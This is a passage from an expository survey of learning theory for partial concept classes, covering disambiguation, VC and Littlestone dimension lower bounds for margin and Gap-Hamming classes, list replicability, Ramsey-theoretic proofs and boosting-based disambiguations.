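The inequality from the proof of the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma also holds for partial classes. At each correction, the group with the true label shatters no more sets than the other group, so the number of shattered sets falls by at least half. There are at most C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d) shattered sets at the start and at least one at the end, so h needs at most about d log₂ n corrections. The positions of the corrections determine the completed function, and there are at most n^(O(d log n)) ways to choose them.

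For n = 1,000 and d = 1, the class starts with at most 1,001 shattered sets, so there are at most nine corrections and about 2.7 × 10²¹ possible results. By comparison, a total class of VC dimension 1 on 1,000 points has at most 1,001 functions, and there are about 10³⁰¹ functions on those points in all. Partial classes built from bicliques need fewer functions than the general bound allows. Fox proves that n bicliques never require more than 2^((log₂ 4n)²/4) colours, which is about 6 × 10¹⁰ for n = 1,000.

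A more careful version of the prediction argument works on all the natural numbers at once. For any partial class of finite VC dimension d, it gives a single disambiguation that produces at most m^(O(d log m)) patterns on the first m points, for every m. When the class is H_∞, this disambiguation must have infinite VC dimension, but each set it shatters contains at most about d(log m)² of the first m points.

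The upper bound also partly repairs the original plan for robust learning. Suppose the maxima of functions from k real-valued classes shatter m points with gap γ, and let D be the sum of the k fat-shattering dimensions. On those m points, the corresponding partial classes have disambiguations that together produce at most m^(O(D log m)) distinct ORs. Shattering requires 2^m of them, so m is at most of order D(log D)². *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations* proves a bound of this form with explicit constants. It leaves open whether the smaller bound claimed in 2019, proportional to D log k, is true, although its authors believe it is for maxima.

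### Classes that are learnable online

Alon and colleagues also asked whether every partial class of finite Littlestone dimension, meaning one that a learner can predict online with a bounded number of mistakes, has a learnable disambiguation. H_∞ does not answer this, because its Littlestone dimension is infinite. They show that a partial class of Littlestone dimension d has a disambiguation with at most on the order of n^d functions on any n points, and disambiguating the classes H_n takes far more functions than any fixed power of n.

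Cheung and colleagues showed that the answer is no by swapping the roles of points and concepts. The vertices of the graph become the points, and each biclique becomes a partial concept that is 0 on one of its sides, 1 on the other, and ⋆ elsewhere. One vertex labelled 0 and another labelled 1 determine the target, because the edge between them belongs to only one biclique. The learner predicts 0 until a 1 appears. If it has already seen a 0, it identifies the target after this one mistake. Otherwise it predicts 1 until a 0 appears, and identifies the target after two mistakes. The Littlestone dimension is therefore at most 2.

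From any disambiguation, we choose one total function for each biclique and colour each vertex with the list of values these functions give it. Adjacent vertices lie on opposite sides of some biclique, so their lists differ, and the number of different lists is at least the chromatic number. Each list is a total function on the set of bicliques. There are more lists than any fixed power of the number of bicliques, so by the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma the VC dimension of the class of lists grows without limit.

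Exchanging points and concepts in a total class of VC dimension d gives a class of VC dimension at most 2^(d+1) − 1. The VC dimension of the disambiguation must therefore grow with that of the lists, though possibly only logarithmically. Cheung and colleagues obtain a lower bound of order log log n, where n is now the number of vertices. To express the bound in terms of n, they needed a graph with a limited number of vertices. Earlier constructions did not provide one, so they built their own. A union of separate copies again gives a single class with no disambiguation of finite VC dimension.

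Any class of Littlestone dimension 2 on n points has a disambiguation with O(n²) functions, and therefore with VC dimension O(log n). Cheung and colleagues left open whether their lower bound could be raised to order log n. Bourneuf and colleagues have since found an example of Littlestone dimension 1. No example can have Littlestone dimension 0, because each point would then have only one possible label and a single total function would fit every sample.

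## No total class replaces the margin class in every dimension

Alon and colleagues asked for a disambiguation of the margin class whose VC dimension, or even Littlestone dimension, is bounded in terms of γ alone, regardless of the dimension N of the space. Blondal and colleagues ruled out such a bound for the Littlestone dimension in 2025. In September 2026, Bourneuf and colleagues ruled it out for the VC dimension, which is the stronger result. Both groups worked with data on the unit sphere and boundaries through the origin. H_{R,γ} includes this case after rescaling, so the negative answers apply to it too.

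The two proofs for the margin class use topology and Ramsey theory. The counting argument that worked for the biclique class cannot work here, because it requires every disambiguation to contain more functions on n points than any fixed power of n. The margin class has Littlestone dimension at most 1/γ², so on any n points it has a disambiguation with only about n^(1/γ²) functions. Exchanging points and concepts, as Cheung and colleagues did, does not help, because w and x play the same role in w·x.

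### Learners that repeat their outputs

Two people who run the same learning algorithm on separate samples from the same source will usually get different hypotheses. List replicability measures how far a learner can avoid this. A learner has list size L at accuracy ε if, for every δ, there is a sample size that works for every realisable distribution D. The sample size works for D if there are L total functions, each with error at most ε on D, such that the learner returns one of them with probability at least 1 − δ. These functions can depend on D. The list replicability number of a class is the smallest L that is enough for every ε.

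Halfspaces in the plane show why a list of one function is too short. For a unit vector w, let D_w be the uniform distribution on the points of the unit circle at distance at least γ from the boundary of w, labeled by w. Suppose that for every w the learner almost always returns a single function on samples from D_w. Turning w very slightly barely changes the distribution of samples of a fixed size, so the learner must still return the same function most of the time, and that function never changes as w keeps turning. But after half a turn every label has flipped, so a function that had error at most ε < 1/2 at the start has error at least 1 − ε. An accurate learner must therefore divide its outputs between at least two functions for some w.

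In N dimensions, Blondal and colleagues make the same argument with the whole sphere of vectors w. Suppose a learner has list size L, and let α be a small positive number. For each total function h, let C_h be the set of unit vectors w for which h has error below 1/2 on D_w and the learner returns h with probability greater than 1/(L + α). These sets have the following properties:

- They cover the sphere. The L functions on the list for D_w share a probability of at least 1 − δ, so one of them has probability at least (1 − δ)/L, which is more than 1/(L + α) when δ is small.
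- Each set is open, because the error of h and the probability of returning it both vary continuously with w.
- No set contains both w and −w. The distributions D_w and D_{−w} use the same points with opposite labels, so the errors of h on the two add up to 1.

The sphere is compact, so finitely many of the sets cover it. Chase, Chornomaz, Moran and Yehudayoff proved in 2024 that in any such finite cover, some point lies in at least N/2 + 1 of the sets. Their theorem is a variant of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a classical result about continuous maps on spheres. For the vector w at that point, the learner returns at least N/2 + 1 different functions, each with probability greater than 1/(L + α). Probabilities cannot add to more than 1, so N/2 + 1 < L + α. This holds for every positive α, so L is at least N/2 + 1.

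In 10,000 dimensions, every learner therefore needs a list of at least 5,001 functions, even if the margin is 0.9 and the learner is allowed an error of 49%. The number of examples the Perceptron needs does not depend on the dimension N, but no amount of data will confine its outputs to a shorter list.

To show that a list of N functions is enough, Blondal and colleagues run a support vector machine on many separate samples, average the weight vectors, and round the average to the nearest direction in a fixed finite set. With enough samples, the average hardly varies. If the fixed directions are in general position, no point of the sphere is equally close to more than N of them, so the rounding has at most N likely results. In their 2026 paper on tight bounds, they show that the list replicability number is exactly N for every margin below 1/√2 and falls to ⌈N/2⌉ + 1 when the margin is close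 enough to 1.

### Why the Littlestone dimension must grow

For total classes, a small Littlestone dimension guarantees a short list. Ghazi, Golowich, Kumar and Manurangsi showed in 2021 that a total class of Littlestone dimension ℓ has a learner with list size at most 2^(Cℓ²), where C depends only on ε. Suppose a total class G of Littlestone dimension ℓ disambiguates the margin class in N dimensions. The learner for G also learns the margin class, with the same list size. Therefore

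N/2 + 1 ≤ 2^(Cℓ²),

and ℓ is at least a constant times √(log N). This bound grows slowly, since doubling it requires raising N to the fourth power, but it has no limit.

This lower bound is far below the best upper bound. Ordinary halfspaces disambiguate the margin class but have infinite Littlestone dimension. A finite total class of 2^(O(N)) functions also disambiguates the margin class. If a learner predicts with the majority of the functions still consistent with the data, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so this class has Littlestone dimension O(N).

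The result also shows that an equivalence for total classes fails for partial ones. A total class has finite Littlestone dimension exactly when it is list replicable, and exactly when some learner for it satisfies differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the output. The margin class in unbounded dimension is not list replicable, even though it has finite Littlestone dimension and Nguyen, Ullman and Zakynthinou gave a private learner for it whose sample size does not depend on N.

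None of this rules out a disambiguation with small VC dimension. Thresholds on the real line, for example, have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, so they have no finite list either. A total class with small VC dimension and infinite Littlestone dimension could have disambiguated the margin class without contradicting the bound on lists.

### Spheres of distributions

Chornomaz, Moran and Waknine (2025), in *Spherical dimension*, turned the remaining question into one about total classes alone. In the proof above, the map from w to D_w is continuous, and replacing w with −w flips all the labels. The spherical dimension of a class is the largest n for which some map with these two properties takes the n-dimensional sphere into the realisable distributions of the class. (The sphere in N-dimensional space has dimension N − 1.)

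A shattered set of k points gives a sphere of dimension k − 1. We assign each point a label and a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and write each pair as one number whose sign shows the label and whose absolute value is the weight. The possible lists of k numbers form a surface that can be continuously deformed into a round sphere. The spherical dimension is therefore at least the VC dimension minus 1.

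Every distribution D_w is realisable by any disambiguation of the margin class in N dimensions, so the disambiguation's spherical dimension is at least N − 1. Chornomaz and colleagues conjecture that some function of the VC dimension bounds the spherical dimension of every total class. If so, the VC dimension of the disambiguations must grow with N. They also prove a converse under some technical conditions: if total classes of bounded VC dimension can have arbitrarily large spherical dimension, then margin classes in arbitrarily many dimensions have disambiguations whose VC dimension stays bounded.

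They could prove only the first case of the conjecture, that a class of VC dimension 1 has spherical dimension at most 1. This case implies that every disambiguation of the margin class in three-dimensional space has VC dimension at least 2. If the margin is wider than 1/√2, the partial class has VC dimension 1, so every disambiguation already has a larger VC dimension than the partial class in three dimensions.

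The margins in the converse can change with the dimension and may approach 1, so the theorem of Bourneuf and colleagues, which concerns a fixed margin, does not settle the conjecture.

### From the sphere to strings of bits

Bourneuf and colleagues prove that for every margin γ between 0 and 1 and every number k, all disambiguations of the margin class have VC dimension at least k once N is large enough. They first reduce the problem to strings of bits.

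The Hamming distance between two strings of N bits is the number of positions at which they differ. The Gap-Hamming class has a parameter θ between 0 and 1/2 and contains one partial concept for each string w. The concept for w labels a string x with 0 if its distance from w is at most θN and with 1 if the distance is at least (1 − θ)N. It is undefined in between.

The Gap-Hamming class is part of the margin class. If we replace each bit 0 with 1/√N and each bit 1 with −1/√N, every string becomes a unit vector, and two strings at Hamming distance h have inner product 1 − 2h/N. The inner product is at least γ exactly when h ≤ (1 − γ)N/2, and at most −γ exactly when h ≥ (1 + γ)N/2. So the margin class on these vectors is the Gap-Hamming class with θ = (1 − γ)/2 and the two labels swapped. A margin of 0.1 corresponds to θ = 0.45. Any total class that disambiguates the margin class also disambiguates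 this part of it, so it is enough to show that the VC dimension of any total class that disambiguates the Gap-Hamming class must grow.

The same partial function is a standard problem in communication complexity. Two people hold the strings w and x and want to find the label while exchanging as few bits as possible. If they share random coin flips, they can compare a random selection of positions, and the number of positions they need depends on θ but not on N. Blondal and colleagues used their bound on the Littlestone dimension to show that this independence from N also disappears when every pair must have a label, because every total function that extends the partial one requires exchanging at least order log log N bits.

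### Looking for a pattern in the labels

A disambiguation of the Gap-Hamming class gives every pair of strings (w, x) the colour 0 or 1. Pairs within distance θN have colour 0, and pairs at distance (1 − θ)N or more have colour 1. Pairs in between can have either colour.

If the colour depended only on the distance, it would have to change from 0 to 1 at some intermediate distance, and small changes to the strings near that distance would produce a large shattered set. In an arbitrary colouring, the colour may not depend only on the distance. Ramsey theory studies the patterns that appear in every colouring of a large enough structure, which suggests looking for a smaller copy of the cube of bit strings on which it does.

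The copy must also preserve the constraints on near and far pairs. Suppose N = 1,000 and θ = 0.1, and we fix all but ten of the bits. The remaining strings form a ten-dimensional cube, but no two of them differ in more than ten positions, so every pair has colour 0 and we learn nothing. A useful copy has to vary nearly all the bits.

Bourneuf and colleagues show that a conjecture of Kechris, Sokić and Todorčević about partitions into equal parts would give a suitable copy whose colours depend only on the distance. The conjecture is open, so they use a weaker pattern on a discrete torus. A point of the torus is like a row of dials, each with 2r positions. The distance between two positions on a dial is the number of steps the shorter way round, at most r, and the distance between two points is the sum of these distances over all the dials.

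The torus fits inside the cube without distorting distances. For r = 3, for example, the strings 000, 100, 110, 111, 011 and 001 form a cycle of six positions. The Hamming distance between two strings equals their distance on the dial, so neighbouring strings differ in one bit and opposite strings in three. We encode a row of dials in N bits by writing out the strings for all the dials, repeating the whole sequence as often as it fits, and filling the few remaining positions with zeros. Nearby settings still have colour 0 and distant ones colour 1, although θ must be reduced by a constant factor.

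### The Dense Block theorem

*A nearcircumsphere-Ramsey Theorem for Solvable Transitive Configurations* (Pálvölgyi, 2026) proves the Ramsey theorem that supplies the pattern. One of its results concerns any given regular polygon and a sphere whose radius is slightly larger than that of the circle through the polygon's corners. If the sphere's dimension is high enough, then however we colour it with a fixed number of colours, it contains a copy of the polygon with all its corners the same colour.

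László Lovász's theorem on Kneser graphs gives the simplest case. If every string of 2k + 1 bits with exactly k ones is given one of two colours, the theorem implies that some two strings of the same colour have no 1 in common. These strings differ in 2k positions and agree in the remaining one. They therefore form a pattern with a single variable bit, copied into k positions and reversed in another k, and flipping this bit does not change the colour.

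Pálvölgyi extends this to any number of variables and to any finite alphabet on which a finite solvable group of symmetries acts. (A solvable group is one that can be built up in steps from commutative groups.) In every colouring of sufficiently long strings with a fixed number of colours, one can find a pattern of the following kind:

- Each variable has its own block of positions. The blocks are equally large, and together they cover all but a small fraction of the string.
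- Each position in a block holds the variable's letter after some symmetry, which is fixed for that position.
- The positions outside the blocks hold fixed letters.
- Applying any symmetry in the group to any of the variables leaves the colour unchanged.

To use the theorem, Bourneuf and colleagues treat a pair of settings (w, x) as one string. Each letter is a pair of positions on the same dial, one from w and one from x. The symmetries are the rotations and reflections of the dial, applied to both positions at once. A symmetry can turn one pair of positions into another exactly when the distance between the two positions is the same in both pairs. On the pattern, the colour therefore depends only on the list of distances at the n variable dials, called the distance profile.

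Rotations and reflections preserve distances, so the distance between two settings of the full row is the block size times the distance between the corresponding settings of the n variable dials, plus a small constant from the few positions outside the blocks. Near pairs still have colour 0 and far pairs colour 1, again with a somewhat smaller θ.

### Three distances that shatter a set

The rest of the argument uses only the n variable dials. Let r be a power of 3 with 1/r ≤ θ, and consider the distance profiles whose entries are all powers of 3, from 1 to r. The profile (1, …, 1) has colour 0 because its total is at most θrn. The profile (r, …, r) has the largest possible total, so it has colour 1. Let (a_1, …, a_n) be a profile with the largest total among those with colour 0. Tripling any entry below r gives a profile with a larger total, which must have colour 1.

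At least θn entries are below r, because otherwise the total would exceed (1 − θ)rn and the profile would have colour 1. Each corresponding dial will give one point of a shattered set.

The construction uses the positions 0, a, 2a and 3a on a dial. The positions a and 3a are equally far from 2a, but their distances from 0 are a and 3a. Moving a concept's dial from a to 3a therefore changes its distance to a point at 0 but not to a point at 2a. This requires dials with several positions, since two bits can only be at distance 0 or 1.

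For a small example, take three dials with 18 positions each, so r = 9 and the largest total distance is 27. Suppose a pair has colour 0 when its total distance is at most 13 and colour 1 otherwise. The profile (3, 1, 9) has total 13, so its colour is 0. The next larger total that three entries from 1, 3 and 9 can have is 15, so (3, 1, 9) is a suitable choice. Its first two entries are below 9. The points to shatter are (6, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Each is 0 on every dial but one, where it is twice the profile's entry.

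| Concept w | Distances to (0, 2, 0) | Label | Distances to (6, 0, 0) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 9) | 3, 1, 9 | 0 | 3, 1, 9 | 0 |
| (9, 1, 9) | 9, 1, 9 | 1 | 3, 1, 9 | 0 |
| (3, 3, 9) | 3, 1, 9 | 0 | 3, 3, 9 | 1 |
| (9, 3, 9) | 9, 1, 9 | 1 | 3, 3, 9 | 1 |

All four labellings occur. Moving the first dial of w from 3 to 9 changes only the first point's label, and moving the second dial from 1 to 3 changes only the second point's label. The example uses a colouring based on total distance to keep the arithmetic short, but the argument depends only on the colours of (3, 1, 9), (9, 1, 9) and (3, 3, 9).

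In general, the i-th point has 0 on dial i, 2a_j on every other dial j whose entry is below r, and 0 on the remaining dials. To label a chosen set of points 1 and the rest 0, we take the concept with 3a_j on the dials of the chosen points and a_j on all other dials. Each chosen point then has the original profile with one entry tripled, which gets label 1, and every other point has the original profile, which gets label 0. These concepts shatter at least θn points. We can make n arbitrarily large by starting with enough bits, and the original disambiguation also shatters any set shattered inside the pattern.

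Every disambiguation of the margin class in infinite-dimensional space therefore has infinite VC dimension, although the Perceptron learns the class from a bounded number of examples. By the earlier majority-vote argument, total classes of bounded VC dimension cannot even beat chance by a fixed amount on all short samples with margin γ in every dimension.

Bourneuf and colleagues say they suggested the Ramsey-theoretic approach, supplied relevant literature, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and GPT-6 Astra to discover the proofs of their main results. Pálvölgyi reports that ChatGPT contributed significantly to his generalisation of Lovász's theorem but did not supply the main ideas behind his results on spheres.

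### One mistake online, but infinite VC dimension

Cheung and colleagues found a partial class of Littlestone dimension 2 with no disambiguation of finite VC dimension, and asked whether Littlestone dimension 1 guarantees one. The margin class with γ above 1/√2 is a counterexample. At this margin, every data point lies within 45 degrees of w or −w, so two points are less than 90 degrees apart if they share a label and more than 90 degrees apart otherwise. After seeing one labelled point, an online learner can label every later point correctly by checking its angle to the first, so it makes at most one mistake.

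They had also asked about classes that need few functions on any finite set of points. The margin class with γ above 1/√2 needs at most n + 1 functions on any n points, because if the online learner's predictions fill the stars, each concept needs at most one correction, which leaves n + 1 possible results. But n + 1 functions can shatter up to log₂(n + 1) points, so this limit on the number of functions does not keep the VC dimension bounded as n grows.

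Bourneuf and colleagues also construct examples without geometry. They write a partial class as a table with a row for each concept and a column for each point. In their tables, whenever two rows are both defined at the same two columns, all four entries are equal. Even so, every disambiguation has VC dimension at least k.

The construction starts from the table of all 2^k rows of 0s and 1s on k columns. In one copy, stars replace all the 0s, and in a second copy, stars replace all the 1s. A combined table holds the two copies in separate rows and columns, with stars in every other entry. Filling all the stars with 0 restores the first copy, and filling them all with 1 restores the second, so either filling shatters k columns. A mixed filling might restore neither, but a theorem of Reiher and Rödl makes it possible to interlock many copies of the combined table in a much larger one so that,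 however the larger table is filled, at least one combined table has the same value in all its stars.

### What remains open in a fixed dimension

For any fixed N, ordinary halfspaces still disambiguate the margin class and have finite VC dimension. When N is at most 1/γ², their VC dimension is no larger than that of the margin class. For larger N, a well-chosen total class might have a VC dimension much closer to 1/γ² than to N.

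The growth rate of the smallest possible VC dimension as a function of N is unknown. The proof shows that this VC dimension eventually exceeds every fixed number, but does not estimate how many dimensions this takes. The √(log N) bound on the Littlestone dimension does not help, because a class's VC dimension can be far smaller.

It is also unclear what happens when the margin widens as the dimension grows. Frick, Hosseini and Vasileuski consider pairs of N-bit strings, labeled 0 if the strings are within distance t and 1 if they are at distance N − t or more. They conjecture that the VC dimension of every disambiguation grows with t, however large N is. Bourneuf and colleagues prove this when t is a fixed fraction of N. If t grows more slowly than N, the corresponding margin, 1 − 2t/N, approaches 1, and their theorem does not apply.

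## Two margin assumptions that a total class can state

Alon and colleagues describe two margin assumptions that can be expressed with total classes of finite VC dimension. The first requires only that points with different labels lie at least a fixed distance apart, so the boundary between them can have any shape. The second allows every target that a boosting algorithm can learn from a fixed set of simple rules.

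### Points with different labels lie far apart

The domain is the ball of radius 1 in N-dimensional space, and γ is a fixed distance. The class contains every partial concept whose 0-points are at least γ away from its 1-points. Here γ is the whole gap between the labels, whereas for halfspaces it was the distance from the data to the boundary, so the gap was 2γ. The assumption suits nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new point the label of the closest training example. If that example is less than γ away, the prediction must be correct.

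A γ-packing is a set of points that are pairwise at least γ apart. The VC dimension of the partial class equals the γ-packing number of the ball, which is the size of the largest γ-packing in it. The class shatters every γ-packing, because points with different labels are at least γ apart under any labelling, so the class contains the partial concept that has this labelling and is undefined elsewhere. The class shatters no other set, because any other set contains two points less than γ apart, and no concept in the class can give them different labels.

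To build a total class, Alon and colleagues take a γ/2-packing x_1, …, x_m of the largest possible size. Every point of the ball is less than γ/2 from some x_i, since otherwise we could add it to the packing. They then divide the ball into m cells by assigning each point to the nearest x_i, with ties going to the lower index. Two points in the same cell are both less than γ/2 from the same x_i, so they are less than γ apart. A partial concept therefore never takes both values in one cell.

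The total class consists of the 2^m functions that are constant on each cell. To extend a partial concept, we give each cell the value the concept takes there, or 0 if the concept is undefined throughout the cell. The total class has VC dimension m, the γ/2-packing number, because it shatters x_1, …, x_m and 2^m functions cannot shatter more than m points.

In one dimension, the ball is the interval from −1 to 1. With γ = 0.5, the largest γ-packing is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, so the partial class has VC dimension 5. The largest 0.25-packing has nine points, so the total class has 512 functions and VC dimension 9. Suppose the target is 0 up to −0.3, undefined between −0.3 and 0.2, and 1 from 0.2 onwards. The cell around −0.25 runs from −0.375 to −0.125 and contains points labelled 0 but none labelled 1, so it gets the value 0. The cell around 0 contains no data, so it can take either value.

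This general recipe cuts the interval more finely than necessary. We can instead use the five cells [−1, −0.5), [−0.5, 0), [0, 0.5), [0.5, 1) and {1}, since none of them contains two points 0.5 apart. They give a total class of 32 functions with VC dimension 5, so in one dimension we can state the assumption without increasing the VC dimension. By the bound for finite classes, ERM over these 32 functions needs 162 examples for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, compared with 217 for the 512 functions.

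Both VC dimensions grow exponentially with N. The balls of radius γ around the points of a largest γ-packing cover the unit ball, so by volume the packing has at least (1/γ)^N points. The balls of radius γ/2 around the same points do not overlap and fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ/2, so the packing has at most (1 + 2/γ)^N points. For γ = 0.5, these bounds give the following figures.

| Dimension N | VC dimension of the partial class | VC dimension of the total class |
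|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 9.8 million | 1.0 million to 3.5 billion |
| 100 | at least 10³⁰ | at least 10⁶⁰ |

The partial class itself is therefore hard to learn in high dimensions. The orthogonal unit vectors e_1, …, e_N are √2 apart, so the class shatters all of them whenever γ is at most √2. In 10,000 dimensions, a linear margin of 0.1 rules out shattering all of these vectors, but an assumption about distances alone does not.

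### Targets that boosting can learn

Boosting combines many hypotheses, each only slightly better than guessing, into one accurate classifier, usually by a vote. The hypotheses come from a base class B, which is typically very simple. A common choice is decision stumps, which compare a single coordinate with a threshold and predict 1 on one side and 0 on the other. In *Boosting Simple Learners*, Alon, Gonen and colleagues (2020) asked which targets boosting can learn from a given base class.

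A boosting algorithm such as AdaBoost repeatedly puts more weight on the examples that its earlier hypotheses got wrong, then looks for a hypothesis that does well under the new weights. It needs such a hypothesis to exist whatever the weights are. A labelled sample is γ-realisable by B if, for every choice of non-negative weights on the examples that sum to 1, some hypothesis in B has weighted error at most (1 − γ)/2. When γ = 1, some hypothesis must fit the sample perfectly. As γ falls towards 0, the required advantage over random guessing shrinks to 0. The partial class H_γ contains every partial concept for which all finite labelled samples are γ-realisable.

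No stump fits three points on a line labelled 1, 0, 1 from left to right, but three stumps each misclassify only one point, a different one each time. For any distribution over the points, the three weighted errors add up to 1, so one of them is at most 1/3, and the sample is γ-realisable with γ = 1/3. A majority vote of the three stumps is correct on all three points.

Three stumps also suffice for labels 1, 0, 1, 0, because we can choose them so that each point is misclassified by only one. For five points with alternating labels and equal weights, every stump has error at least 2/5, which is too large. For γ = 1/3, a sample on the line is therefore γ-realisable exactly when its labels change at most three times. The total functions with at most three changes disambiguate H_γ, and both classes have VC dimension 4.

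### A vote of bounded size

For a general base class B of VC dimension d, Alon and colleagues disambiguate H_γ with majority votes. If a sample of n examples fits a concept in H_γ, then for every weighting of the examples, some hypothesis in B has weighted error at most (1 − γ)/2. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is then a single probability distribution P over B such that, on each example, a hypothesis drawn from P is wrong with probability at most (1 − γ)/2. In a vote weighted by P, the correct label therefore leads by at least γ on every example. This lead, called the margin of the vote, also appears in the margin bounds for boosted classifiers.

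The distribution P may involve many hypotheses, so the next step is to draw k of them at random from P and take an unweighted majority vote. By Hoeffding's inequality, the vote is wrong on any one example with probability at most e^(−kγ²/2). Over n examples, these probabilities add up to less than 1 once k exceeds 2 ln(n)/γ², so some draw gives a vote that is right on all n. For γ = 0.1, that means 1,382 hypotheses for a thousand examples and 2,764 for a million. A total class must fit samples of every length, so this bound would require votes of unlimited size.

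Uniform convergence removes the dependence on n. Each point x defines a function on B that takes a hypothesis b to its prediction b(x). These functions form the dual class of B, and its VC dimension d* is called the dual VC dimension. The drawn hypotheses are a sample from P, so uniform convergence for the dual class applies to all points x at once. With k of order d*/γ², there is a positive probability that, at every point, the share of drawn hypotheses predicting 1 differs from its expected value by less than γ/2. The majority vote is then correct on every example in the sample.

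The class of all majority votes of k hypotheses from B therefore disambiguates H_γ. On n points, B produces at most (n + 1)^d labellings, so the votes produce at most (n + 1)^(dk). Shattering n points requires 2^n labellings, so the votes can shatter at most on the order of dk·log(dk) points. With k of order d*/γ², the VC dimension of the total class is at most Õ(d·d*/γ²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

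Much smaller votes are not always possible. When B is the class of halfspaces in N dimensions, *Boosting Simple Learners* proves that any boosting algorithm that outputs a majority vote must sometimes use about (1/γ)^(2N/(N+1)) hypotheses, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on N. The exponent approaches 2 as N grows.

### The cost of the dual dimension

The dual VC dimension d* is the size of the largest set of hypotheses whose predictions on a point x take every possible pattern of 0s and 1s as x varies. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) constructs classes for which d* reaches its upper limit, 2^(d+1) − 1. For many standard classes, including halfspaces, d and d* are each bounded by a polynomial in the other.

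Decision stumps are an exception. In N dimensions, their VC dimension is only of order log N, but d* is exactly N. N stumps, one for each axis with its threshold at 0, produce all 2^N patterns, since every combination of signs occurs at some point. Any larger set has two stumps on the same axis, and those two never produce all four patterns. The bound for the total class is therefore roughly N/γ².

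The partial class H_γ is smaller. *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (da Cunha, Larsen and Zou, 2026) proves that its VC dimension is at most of order d/γ² for every base class, which removes the logarithmic factors from an earlier bound. The proof resembles the averaging argument for halfspaces. Suppose H_γ shatters n points, and label the points by coin flips. Under equal weights, some hypothesis in B must agree with the labels on at least γn more points than it disagrees on. Because B has VC dimension d, the expected value of the largest such lead is at most of order √(dn). So γn is at most of order √(dn), which means n is at most of order d/γ².

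da Cunha and colleagues analyse an algorithm that runs AdaBoost on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. It needs on the order of (d/γ² + log(1/δ))/ε examples, so learning does not require the factor d* either.

Alon and colleagues asked whether H_γ always has a disambiguation whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in d and 1/γ. The majority votes achieve this when d* is polynomial in d, but the general question still appears to be open.

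Stumps connect this question to the margin class. Consider vectors x with N entries, each 1 or −1, and let w be another such vector. For each coordinate i, a stump predicts w_i·x_i, which we count as one vote. Wherever |w·x| is at least γN, the winning label leads by at least a fraction γ of the votes. The Gap-Hamming concepts with θ = (1 − γ)/2 therefore all belong to H_γ for stumps. The theorem of Bourneuf and colleagues then implies that every disambiguation of this H_γ has a VC dimension that grows without limit as N increases. This does not settle the question, because the VC dimension of stumps also grows, like log N. The answer would be no if the VC dimension of the disambiguations had to grow faster than every power of log N, but the theorem gives no rate.

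### From a weak fit to a full disambiguation

The same construction underlies the earlier result (Proposition 10 in the paper by Alon and colleagues) that if a total class G beats chance by a fixed amount on every short sample that fits a partial class H, then majority votes from G disambiguate H.

In terms of boosting, if every short sample has a member of G with error at most (1 − γ)/2, then every longer sample that fits H is γ/2-realisable by G. Going from short samples to long ones halves the advantage. For example, if every short sample has a member of G with error at most 40%, then for any weights on a long sample that fits H, some member of G has error at most 45%. H therefore lies inside the boosting class with base class G and parameter γ/2.

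Alon and colleagues compare the proposition to a compactness theorem, because a condition on samples of bounded length controls samples of every length. For a perfect fit, checking samples of about 100d points is enough.

The proposition needs one class G that works for all samples. If G could change with the set of points, a weak fit would be easy. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* proves that, on any fixed set of n points, a partial class of VC dimension d needs at most (1/ε)^(c·d·log(1/ε)) total functions to match every partial concept with mistakes on at most εn points, where c is a constant. This number does not depend on n or, for halfspaces with a fixed margin, on the dimension of the space. But different sets of points may need different functions, and in infinite-dimensional space, a single class containing the functions for all finite sets must have infinite VC dimension.

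### Why neither construction works for halfspaces in every dimension

The cells disambiguate halfspaces with margin γ on the unit ball, because points with different labels are at least 2γ apart. However, the total class allows every labelling of the cells, so it does not use the flatness of the boundary. For γ = 0.1 in ten dimensions, there are at least 10¹⁰ cells and its VC dimension is equally large, while ordinary halfspaces in ten dimensions have VC dimension 11.

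Majority votes would give a dimension-free class if some base class had both a bounded VC dimension d and a fixed advantage γ over guessing in every dimension. A bound on d also bounds the dual VC dimension d*, so the votes would then have bounded VC dimension. However, the theorem of Bourneuf and colleagues rules out such a base class. Ordinary halfspaces have the largest possible advantage, γ = 1, but their VC dimension grows in proportion to N. On vectors with entries 1 and −1, scaled to length 1, stumps have an advantage at least equal to the linear margin, and their VC dimension is only of order log N. But their dual dimension is N, so the bound on their votes is no better than the VC dimension of ordinary halfspaces.

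## Data on an unknown subspace or manifold

A manifold is a surface that looks flat near each of its points, just as a circle looks like a line up close and a sphere looks like a plane. Its dimension d is usually much smaller than the ambient dimension N, the number of coordinates in the data. Whether a total class can express a manifold assumption depends on what we know about the manifold in advance.

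If the manifold is known, the learner can use it as the domain. For example, if data lie on a known 10-dimensional subspace of a 10,000-dimensional space, the learner can describe each point with ten coordinates, and halfspaces through the origin in those coordinates have VC dimension 10. The problem is harder when the manifold is unknown.

### An unknown linear subspace

Suppose the data lie on an unknown k-dimensional subspace V, with k < N, and a halfspace through the origin gives the labels. The partial class has one concept for each choice of V and weight vector w. The concept equals 1 at the points of V where w·x ≥ 0, equals 0 at the other points of V, and is ⋆ outside V.

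This class has VC dimension k. A concept that realizes a labeling of a shattered set must be defined on every point in the set, so the set lies in a single k-dimensional subspace. Halfspaces through the origin shatter at most k points in such a subspace, and the vectors e_1, …, e_k are a shattered set of size k.

Ordinary halfspaces disambiguate the class, but their VC dimension is N. We get a much smaller total class by replacing every star with 0, so that each function is 1 on half of a subspace and 0 everywhere else. To bound its VC dimension, we count the labellings it produces on n points, where n ≥ k:

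- Each subspace V contains some of the n points. At most k of these span all the others in V, so choosing those few determines the whole subset. There are at most (en/k)^k choices.
- By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, halfspaces label the points in V in at most (en/k)^k ways.

The class therefore produces at most (en/k)^(2k) labellings of n points, and shattering them requires 2^n. When n = 10k, the upper bound is about 739^k and the required number is 1,024^k, and the gap widens as n grows. So the VC dimension is below 10k in any ambient dimension, and a total class can express the assumption.

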